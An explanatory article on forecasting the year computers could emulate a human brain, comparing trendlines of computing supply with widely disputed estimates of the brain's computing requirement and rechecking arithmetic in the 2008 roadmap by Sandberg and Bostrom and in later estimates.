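# How to report forecasts that set an exponential trend against a disputed quantity: brain-emulation computing estimates

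## The parts of the forecast

Whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. It would give neuroscientists a test bed for experiments. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that copyable brains could change the economy so much that even a small chance of them deserves study. They forecast dates to find out whether emulation falls within the period policymakers have to plan for, and whether another technology might overtake it.

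The hardware part of that forecast is the year in which computers will be powerful enough to emulate a human brain. It depends on two quantities. Supply, S, is the computing power that a stated budget buys in a given year, and it has grown exponentially for decades. The requirement, R, is the computing power that the emulation needs. To get a date, a forecaster extrapolates the growth of S to the year in which it reaches R. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this type, which Carlsmith (2020) discusses in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

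Forecasters can estimate S from decades of published speeds and prices, but experts dispute R, for which published values range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second.

### Units and scales

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a set of digits multiplied by a number raised to a power, as in scientific notation, and one operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Multiplying 3.2 × 10^4 by 2 × 10^3 to get 6.4 × 10^7 is one operation. The V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs about 10^14 operations per second.

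An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude, or 1,000 times, faster than one that runs at 10^15. The number of orders is the base-ten logarithm of the ratio, here log10(1,000) = 3.

FLOP/s figures can count different kinds of operation, because chips can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists NVIDIA's B200 chip at about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and about 4 × 10^13 with four-bit numbers. This makes the supply of computing ambiguous by about a factor of ten, apart from any uncertainty about how much computing a brain emulation needs.

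Quantities this far apart don't fit on an ordinary chart. If 10^13 were one centimetre above the bottom of the page, 10^17 would be a hundred metres up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. With one centimetre per order of magnitude, 10^13 and 10^17 are four centimetres apart, and the point halfway between them is 10^15. A quantity that grows tenfold in a fixed period rises one centimetre in each period, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The requirement, if it doesn't change, is a horizontal line, and the forecast is the year in which the two lines cross.

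The doubling time and the decade time both describe the steepness of the supply line. The doubling time is how long supply takes to double. The decade time, written D, is how long it takes to grow tenfold ("decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years). Since 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10, a decade time is about 3.32 doubling times, and a doubling time of 18 months makes D almost exactly five years. The conversion is worth redoing when reading old forecasts. For the 500 fastest supercomputers between 1993 and 2003, Sandberg and Bostrom quote a doubling time of 13.5 months and convert it to a decade time of 3.82 years, but 13.5 months times 3.32 is 3.74 years.

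### The crossing date

Call the starting year t0 and the supply in that year, for a stated budget, S0. Supply in any later year t is then

S = S0 · 10^((t − t0)/D)

The crossing date is the year in which S equals R. Putting R in place of S and taking base-ten logarithms of both sides gives

t = t0 + D · log10(R/S0)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a budget buys 10^15 FLOP/s in 2025, the decade time is five years, and the requirement is 10^18 FLOP/s. R/S0 is 1,000, its logarithm is 3, and three decade times are 15 years, so the crossing date is 2040. Each further order of magnitude in R would add five years. If R were smaller than S0, the logarithm would be negative and the crossing date would be before 2025.

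The budget is the easiest part of the forecast to overlook, because it enters only through S0. If a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the computing power, the date moves three decade times earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom make this adjustment. For supercomputers, they put D at 3.7 years, so raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion moves their dates 11.1 years earlier.

But their supercomputer dates for $1 million seem to start from the wrong budget. For a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s they give 2019. With D at 3.7 years, the formula yields 2019 only if S0 in 2008 was about 10^15 FLOP/s. That was the speed of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of the day, which they price at about $100 million. By their own figure for performance per dollar, $1 million would have bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, and the crossing date becomes 2026. The same check works for the other supercomputer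 dates they give, so all of them are probably 7.4 years too early for the stated budget. (Their separate dates for commodity computers do fit $1 million.)

### Three reasons why published requirements differ

Some of the spread in R is ordinary measurement error. Carlsmith cites a count of 86.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion. If R is proportional to the number of neurons and D is five years, an error of that size moves the crossing date by only ten or eleven weeks. Other measurable quantities are less certain. Among the estimates Carlsmith collects, one from 1989 uses a rate of ten signals per second for each synapse, the junction between two neurons, while one from 1998 uses a hundred. That tenfold difference moves the crossing date by five years. Better instruments and larger samples would narrow both errors.

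A bigger reason is that nobody knows which of the brain's mechanisms an emulation has to include, which is why *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Sandberg and Bostrom frame this as a question of scale separation, meaning whether a system's large-scale behaviour depends on its small-scale details. A computer's mostly doesn't, so a programmer can emulate an old machine bit by bit and ignore the electric currents in its circuits. But predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid requires simulating the small ones as well. If the brain separates at the level of the synapse, a simple rule for each synapse can replace its chemistry and R is comparatively low, but if it separates only at the level of individual molecules, R is higher by many orders of magnitude.

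In principle, researchers can settle this by modelling the same piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and seeing how much they can leave out before its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues want to start with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can hope to measure nearly everything. The work may be slow, and recordings alone may not be enough. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate freely. The methods revealed structure in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. In the meantime, experts rely on different defaults. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for proof that more detail matters, while others start from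 the full biology and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. As a result, two people can read the same literature and arrive at very different values of R.

The remaining reason is that the published numbers do not all measure the same thing. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, which isn't yet a clear question, even though bridges can be built from bricks. Likewise, brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any figure in FLOP/s depends on a rule for translating what brains do into such arithmetic. One rule counts a single operation each time a neuron or a connection could fire, while another counts the arithmetic in a model of the brain's cells.

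Carlsmith separates four things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain:

- the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method at all
- the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's own
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers could realistically find or train
- some looser analogy with the computers that people build

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the tasks. This is an estimate of a sufficient amount, not the minimum, just as 100,000 bricks might be enough for a bridge even if nobody knows the fewest it could be built with. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts the figure but describes it as the amount "needed" to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way, which changes the claim from a sufficient amount to a required one.

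Emulation is a different target again, because it must reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Even people who aim for emulation can want different things from it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour from one that is recognisably a particular person's brain. Some participants at the workshop behind their roadmap thought that reproducing the properties of an individual brain would require a finer level of detail.

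More data cannot settle a disagreement of this sort. Suppose two researchers had a perfect record of every molecule in a brain. If one counted each signal that crosses a synapse as one operation, and the other counted every arithmetic step in a simulation of the cell membranes, their totals would differ by orders of magnitude without either having made a mistake. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, uses "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. The only way to reduce it is to define the quantity more fully, and people with different purposes will do that differently. Once they have fixed a definition, any remaining disagreement is about facts, and evidence can reduce it.

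In practice the reasons get mixed up. Sharma writes that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer", and explains the range from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by which neural events one counts as operations. On that explanation, the range reflects a choice of definition. But Sharma also takes the hundredfold range as a measure of how much remains unknown about cognition, which would mean it reflects ignorance. Both may be partly true. The difference matters because a forecaster can reasonably expect ignorance to shrink over the coming decades, but has no reason to expect the same of a choice between definitions.

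### Enough hardware is not a working emulation

A computer that reaches R still needs a brain model to run. Sandberg and Bostrom list three capabilities that emulation depends on: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a software model, and simulating the model. The crossing date concerns only the third.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that having enough computing power doesn't guarantee a working emulation. It has 302 neurons, and their connections have been mapped since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modern graphics processor could run an emulation of it. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could cite no simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite models that reproduced specific behaviours. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how each responds to its inputs. Sandberg and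 Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons were lacking, probably because the cells are so small. The best recordings in the 2025 report still cover only about half of the neurons.

For the human brain the imbalance is much greater. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so if R is 10^18, the crossing date has already passed for a budget the size of El Capitan's. Researchers have run a simplified model at roughly human scale on 14,000 graphics processors. But the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons in it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

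FLOP/s measures only part of the hardware requirement. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication between chips are sufficient to keep the processors busy. For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, rather than raw processing power. They also report that peak FLOP/s has grown about threefold every two years, while the data rate of the links has grown only 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 4.2 years for FLOP/s and 13.7 years for the links. If the links are the limit on emulation, each missing order of magnitude would take more than three times as long as a forecast in FLOP/s suggests.

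## Why estimates of the requirement differ so widely

Most published values of R come from multiplying three numbers: how many parts the brain model has, how many operations it takes to update one part, and how many updates each part needs per second. Sandberg and Bostrom do this for a series of emulation levels, from groups of neurons down to single molecules. At level 4, the spiking neural network, the model follows the spikes that neurons send each other (brief electrical pulses) and the strength of each connection. They assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection at each time step, and 1,000 steps per second, which makes

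10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s

Their table has 10^18 instead, a mismatch that Carlsmith noticed and that looks like a slip. These are the levels for which they give a figure:

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes and connection strengths | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
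| 5 | Electrical state of each segment of each neuron | 10^15 segments | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Random motion of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

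The table estimates the computing power required for each level, but not which level an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants seemed to place the required level between 4 and 6, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s as published. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

Finer parts also change faster, so simulating them requires shorter time steps. This explains most of the jump at the bottom of the table, where between levels 9 and 10 the number of parts grows by a factor of 10^4 and the number of steps per second by a factor of 10^9.

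The roadmap's Level 5 estimate contains an arithmetic error. It assumes that each segment, or compartment, needs 10^3 operations per millisecond, so 10^15 compartments need 10^21 FLOP/s. The published figure is 10^22 because the roadmap multiplies by 10^4 time steps per second, as if each step needed 10^3 operations. An appendix to the same roadmap estimates 1.2 × 10^18 for nearly the same model, which seems to be too low. It uses 1,200 operations per compartment per second, but Carlsmith, citing the same source, gives 1,200 per millisecond. With that correction the appendix figure is also about 10^21, so the gap of four orders of magnitude between the two published figures disappears when both use the same unit of time.

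### Synapses, retinas and microtubules

The appendix also collects other people's estimates, most of which count synapses. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection to get 2 × 10^16. For his own earlier estimate, in 1998, Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17. Carlsmith found estimates of this type from 10^12 to 10^17 and traced most of the variation to the assumed number of synapses and firing rate. The estimates' rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they share a method and an error in it would affect them all.

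Evidence has narrowed the range for one input, the firing rate. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 with that range lowers the estimate from 2 × 10^16 to between 10^13 and 10^14.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. Computer-vision programs can partly imitate what the retina does, and he estimated that this takes about 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave about 10^14. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation and got 10^12 to 10^14. This method compares only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require deciding which chemical details matter. But it assumes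 that the rest of the brain resembles the retina, and scaling up by a factor of 100,000 could introduce large errors. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also use much more computing than Moravec's figure suggests, although Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

The physicist Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate is at the other extreme. It is based on microtubules, the protein filaments that help cells keep their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom report it as about 10^28 operations per second for the brain, assuming that the filaments' building blocks store bits and can switch every nanosecond. Carlsmith reports 10^21 from the same work. Both figures count physical events that could in principle carry information, whether or not those events affect thought or behaviour. Carlsmith leaves microtubules out of his analysis.

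### Enough to do what a brain does

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any task that a human brain can, given the right software. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. The definition excludes consciousness and continuity with a particular person. Because only inputs and outputs count, a machine could meet this standard without being an emulation, and Carlsmith's figure might be lower than the roadmap's even if everyone agreed about the biology.

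He uses four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, as Moravec did, and scales up.
- The limit method starts from energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second.
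- The communication method starts from the rate at which the brain moves information around, and asks how much arithmetic computers with a similar rate can do.

Most of his confidence rests on the mechanistic method. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or summarise much of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation is

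(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 operations per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The low figure of one operation comes from modeling a spike as a fixed increase or decrease in the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high figure of 100 covers a more realistic response that rises and fades over time, which one engineer estimated at 40 operations, plus a margin for anything else the simple model omits.

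Modelling when neurons fire can take as much computation as modelling their synapses. Simple neuron models take roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 in total. Learning adds to the requirement, but Carlsmith finds it plausible that signalling and learning together take between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

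He gives the functional estimates less weight. He doesn't consider the limit method airtight, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound it suggests. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough for the tasks, and he puts the chance that they need more than 10^21 at under 10%. He gives more specific probabilities in an appendix, but only for one type of brain model, for which his median is also around 10^15. He didn't give such probabilities for the minimum the tasks require, because this would mean answering further questions about how efficient other methods could be.

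These are the judgements of Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Even so, most of the workshop's range of 10^18 to 10^25 lies above the level he considers unlikely. Some of the gap comes from the difference between performing tasks and emulating a brain, and some from the two sides counting differently.

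### Counting time steps or counting spikes

Level 4 of the roadmap and Carlsmith's simplest model describe nearly the same biology: spiking neurons joined by connections of varying strength. With 10^15 synapses, the roadmap's inputs give 10^19 FLOP/s and Carlsmith's give 10^14 to 10^15. The roadmap counts operations for every synapse at every time step, a thousand times a second, whether or not the synapse is active. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second. This difference accounts for three or four orders of magnitude. The rest arises because the roadmap counts ten operations each time and Carlsmith counts one.

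Programmers call these approaches time-based and event-driven simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computation each would need for two models of the human brain. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose charge, and spike when they reach a threshold. The detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each, and has synapses that strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Event-driven simulation reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude, even for the detailed model, whose neurons still need an update at every step, because synapses account for most of the arithmetic and most of them are idle most of the time.

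The saving isn't guaranteed. Tracking a huge number of events takes computing resources too, which can cancel the saving in a densely connected network with a lot of spiking. The software neuroscientists run on graphics processors also mostly lacks the necessary functions.

The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts human-scale simulation at about 10^19 FLOP/s, but the full report suggests a much lower number. The report puts a mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The mouse totals also differ, at about 10^14 FLOP/s in the report and 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 on the website. An event-driven count and a time-based count would be expected to differ by roughly this much, but neither total is labelled as one or the other. Anyone who wants to check can start with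 the 24 datasets in *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026), which are free to reuse.

Neither model is an upper bound. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that highly detailed neurons might need hundreds of compartments, and both models omit glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. They also omit the long-lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory, so an emulation built this way couldn't form new memories and would presumably fail many of Carlsmith's tasks.

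### Memory and the movement of data

All of these figures count arithmetic, which may not be what limits a brain simulation. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used 18,432 of its nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Together those nodes have a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained only 2.4 × 10^16, or about 1% of the peak. (That is the speed the program reached on this machine and not an estimate of R. A simulation that runs slower than life does the same arithmetic over a longer time.)

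Some of the shortfall arises because, when a spike arrives, the processor has to fetch data about the affected synapses from scattered places in memory and then does very little arithmetic with it. The messages between processors are also small, averaging 357 bytes, while network links usually approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. When the team bundled the messages and sent them along better routes, the program ran the same brain model 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

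Memory also sets a minimum size for the machine. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory (2.7 × 10^15 bytes). This is within the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give for human scale, and not far from the roadmap's 8 petabytes for level 4.

Estimates of memory vary much less than estimates of FLOP/s. Between levels 4 and 6, Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimate rises from 8 to 1,000 petabytes, or about two orders of magnitude, while their published FLOP/s estimate rises by seven. Memory depends on how many quantities the model has to store, while FLOP/s also depends on the operations per step and the steps per second. If memory is the real limit, the requirement is much less disputed, at least across the levels the workshop favoured.

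One memory estimate in the roadmap is 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the range. It seems to be a misprint, because the stated assumptions of 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each come to 1.12 × 10^17 bits.

The Shenzhen team saves memory in a way that wouldn't work for an emulation. The synapses in its simulation are random draws from a statistical description of the brain, so the program can discard them and regenerate the same ones as needed. In a test on a small part of the brain, this cut memory use to 22% of the baseline, while compression that kept the synapses in storage cut it to 65%. An emulation has to store the synapses of one particular brain, so on those figures it would need about three times as much memory as a simulation that regenerates them. Sandberg and Bostrom raised the same objection in 2008 to an earlier simulation that generated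 its connections as it ran.

If data movement is the bottleneck, it may make sense to measure R in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. In a brain, the natural equivalent of following a link is a spike crossing a synapse. The research group AI Impacts, whose estimate Carlsmith summarises, put the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. This is close to Carlsmith's own count of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

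The computers AI Impacts examined could perform about 590 floating-point operations for every edge they traversed. A computer that matched the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS) would therefore have a capacity of roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's simple model counts only one operation for the same event. The two results are compatible because the TEPS figure is the size of a conventional computer that could move messages as fast as a brain does, and much of that computer's arithmetic capacity might go unused. Carlsmith hasn't vetted this method. A forecaster who adopts it also needs a trendline in TEPS.

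### Unit, definition and biology

Part of the spread comes from differences in units, and this part is the easiest to deal with. The lowest published figure, about 10^12 FLOP/s, comes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who estimated in 1996 that the brain handles 10^14 bits per second and divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's number format. Bostrom treated bits as operations and didn't divide. Moravec's figure is in instructions per second, and Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio of instructions to floating-point operations varies by at least two orders of magnitude between computers.

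Precision matters for the same reason. The studies Carlsmith reviews mostly suggest that a synapse stores at most about 5 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic, while LineShine's peak speed is for 64-bit numbers. Someone who compares an 8-bit requirement with a 64-bit peak speed will think the hardware is further away than it is. The choice between time steps and events can also change the total by several orders of magnitude without any disagreement about the brain, though it isn't strictly a choice of unit.

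The effect of differing definitions is harder to isolate, because people who change the target usually change the model as well. Kurzweil's 2005 book comes close to isolating it, with separate estimates for two goals. To match what the brain does, he scaled up from simulations of particular regions. One simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum took 10^8 calculations per second, which scales to 10^15 for the whole brain. To simulate an individual personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse, for a total of up to 10^19 per second, four orders of magnitude higher.

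The requirement also depends on how fast the emulation must run. The roadmap's figures are for an emulation that runs in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the human-scale simulation on 14,000 graphics processors ran 65 to 119 times slower than that. If an emulation at a hundredth of normal speed counts as a success, R falls by a factor of 100, so a forecaster needs to say which speed the figure is for.

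The remaining disagreement, by far the largest part, is about biology. Much of it concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. If one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment per neuron is enough, 10^11 neurons need about 10^17 FLOP/s. The requirement rises to 5 × 10^17 with five compartments per neuron, and to 10^21 with the 10^4 that Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their appendix. Adding chemical detail raises it to 10^25 or more.

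Studies of dendrites support both high and low estimates. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that a seven-layer neural network could accurately predict the spikes of one detailed model neuron. Networks like this take 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, so a whole brain would take 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s if every neuron needed one. But in 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed model neuron with over 90% accuracy just by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. Both teams tested their predictions against other computer models, and Carlsmith notes that nobody really knows how accurate those models are. Beniaguev's result also doesn't show that a smaller network would fail.

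The highest estimate, 10^43 FLOP/s, may matter less in practice. Simulations of individual atoms currently cover a few microseconds at most, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even a single neuron that way. They expect atomic simulations to supply measurements for simpler models. This is a good reason not to plan around the highest estimate, though it doesn't prove that an emulation can work without atomic detail.

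Work from 2026 has clarified the hardware more than the biology. Sharma and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* both take their figures for the brain from older literature. Feng and colleagues provide a new measurement of how a very large machine performs when running the simplest kind of spiking model, but their simulation cannot show whether that model is detailed enough. The simulated synapses never change, because the team judged that there isn't yet enough biological evidence to model learning across a whole brain.

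## Choosing the trendline

The trendline for computing supply depends on which computers the forecaster plots and over which years, even though past computers' speeds and prices are on record. Sandberg and Bostrom used two trendlines. For a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s, one gives 2019 and the other 2042.

To fit a trendline, a forecaster takes the base-ten logarithm of each computer's performance, plots it against the year, and looks for the straight line that passes closest to the points. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If t is the year, y is the logarithm, and a bar marks an average, the slope of that line is

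b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

in orders of magnitude per year, and the decade time D is 1/b.

Suppose a dollar bought 1 unit of performance in 2000, 20 units in 2005 and 100 in 2010. The logarithms are 0, 1.3 and 2, so b is 0.2 and D is five years. The 2005 computer has no effect on the slope because 2005 is the average year. Computers at either end of the period affect the slope most, so the choice of first and last year can matter more than the number of computers in between.

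### The slopes in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom took most of their data from John McCallum's records of computer prices and speeds, and converted the prices to 2007 dollars. The table lists the decade times they report. To isolate the effect of the slope, the last column starts every line at 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008 and gives the year it reaches 10^18.

| Series | Decade time (years) | Year it reaches 10^18 FLOP/s |
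|---|---|---|
| Speed of the top 500 supercomputers, 1993–2008 | 3.7 | 2026 |
| Instructions per second per dollar | 5.6 | 2036 |
| The same series, in 20-year stretches | 3.5 to 8.7 | 2025 to 2051 |
| Data from Kurzweil's 1999 book | 6.7 | 2041 |
| Instructions per second per computer, whatever the price | 7.1 | 2043 |
| LINPACK speed per dollar | 7.7 | 2046 |

(LINPACK is a standard benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations.)

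The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which years are included. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches separately, the decade times (years per tenfold increase) clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, which they tentatively attributed to cheap home computers with weak processors. In the economist William Nordhaus's data, which go back to the 1800s, performance per dollar barely changed until electronic computers arrived in about 1940. A single line through all of his data would be much too flat for the electronic era.

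The roadmap labels two different ranges "95%" for the same decade time (the time a tenfold increase takes). The narrow range, 5.3 to 5.9 years, comes from resampling the computers in the data. The wide one, 3.5 to 8.7 years, matches the spread between the fits to 20-year stretches, so it isn't a confidence interval in the ordinary sense. Under the roadmap's formula for commodity computers, $1 million first buys 10^18 FLOP/s between 2040 and 2044 with the narrow range, and between 2029 and 2062 with the wide one. The narrow range is right only if a single slope held throughout, and the 20-year fits suggest that it didn't.

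The budget affects the slope as well as the starting point. Among computers of similar price, decade times ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest computers improved fastest.

The requirement is in FLOP/s, and the only series in the roadmap that measures FLOP/s per dollar directly is the LINPACK one, with a decade time of 7.7 years. For their dates, Sandberg and Bostrom instead used the longer and less noisy record of instructions per second. They assumed that FLOP/s grow as the 0.88 power of instructions, which lengthens the decade time from 5.6 years to 6.4. That choice is defensible, since fewer computers had LINPACK results. But with 7.7 years and the same starting point, their commodity date for 10^18 FLOP/s would be 2050 instead of 2042.

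The 3.7-year figure has a more serious problem. The roadmap presents it as a trend in supercomputer performance per dollar, but it comes from the TOP500 list, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers that doesn't include prices. The number of processors per machine was growing exponentially at the time. If the bigger machines also cost more, performance per dollar was growing more slowly than performance.

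The price comes from a single machine, Roadrunner, and other machines of the period would have given different starting points. A small home-built cluster called Microwulf cost $48 per billion FLOP/s, while a Sun mainframe cost more than $496. If the price falls tenfold every 3.7 years, that tenfold difference shifts the forecast by another 3.7 years.

A forecaster who thinks memory is the limit needs a different trendline. Memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, and the roadmap's memory dates for levels 4 to 6 run from 2019 to 2029, while its commodity dates for processing run from 2042 to 2087. Memory access times improved more slowly, taking 18.9 years for a tenfold gain. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed this mismatch and suggested that emulations might need many processors, each with its own memory.

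### The $1 million label

For their table of dates, Sandberg and Bostrom paired the optimistic 3.7-year slope with the cautious 6.4-year one. The supercomputer column has the budget error described earlier, and their own formula is enough to correct it:

millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

When the formula uses $100 million, the price of Roadrunner, it reproduces every date that the roadmap lists under "$1 million". The third column below gives the formula's dates for an actual $1 million.

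| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer date as published | Supercomputer date for $1 million, recomputed | Commodity date for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |
| 10^26 | 2048 | 2056 | 2093 |
| 10^27 | 2052 | 2059 | 2100 |
| 10^30 | 2063 | 2070 | 2119 |
| 10^43 | 2111 | 2118 | 2201 |

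The correction narrows the gap between the two columns from 23 years to 16 at 10^18 and from 35 to 27 at 10^22. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in slopes. The two formulas differ by only a factor of three in 2008, but each further order of magnitude takes about 2.7 years longer on the commodity line.

The label also makes the adjustment for bigger budgets wrong. Subtracting the roadmap's 11.1 years for a $1 billion project from the printed 2019 gives 2008, which is the formula's date for $100 billion. The formula's date for $1 billion is 2015.

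The roadmap concludes that emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough. After the correction, this conclusion still holds on the supercomputer trendline, which gives 2041 for a budget of $1 million. The commodity trendline gives 2068 for the same budget, so the conclusion holds there only if the budget rises to about $1 billion, which brings the date forward to 2049.

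Later summaries of mind uploading have copied the supercomputer column with its "$1 million" label. Some leave out the commodity column, so their readers see the 2019 date for a spiking neural network but not the 2042 date from the same table.

A chart that often accompanies online introductions to the subject has a related problem. It draws the computing requirements estimated by Kurzweil and by Sandberg and Bostrom as horizontal lines, and crosses them with one trendline for the world's fastest supercomputer. The trendline assumes that capacity doubles every 1.1 years, or grows tenfold every 3.65 years, which is almost the same as the roadmap's optimistic slope. The chart doesn't refer to $1 million, so it avoids the labelling error. But the fastest machine of each year costs whatever its owner was willing to pay, so the crossing points don't show when any fixed budget would be enough.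 And with only one trendline, the chart shows disagreement about the brain's requirements but not about how fast computing will grow.

### Hardware since 2008

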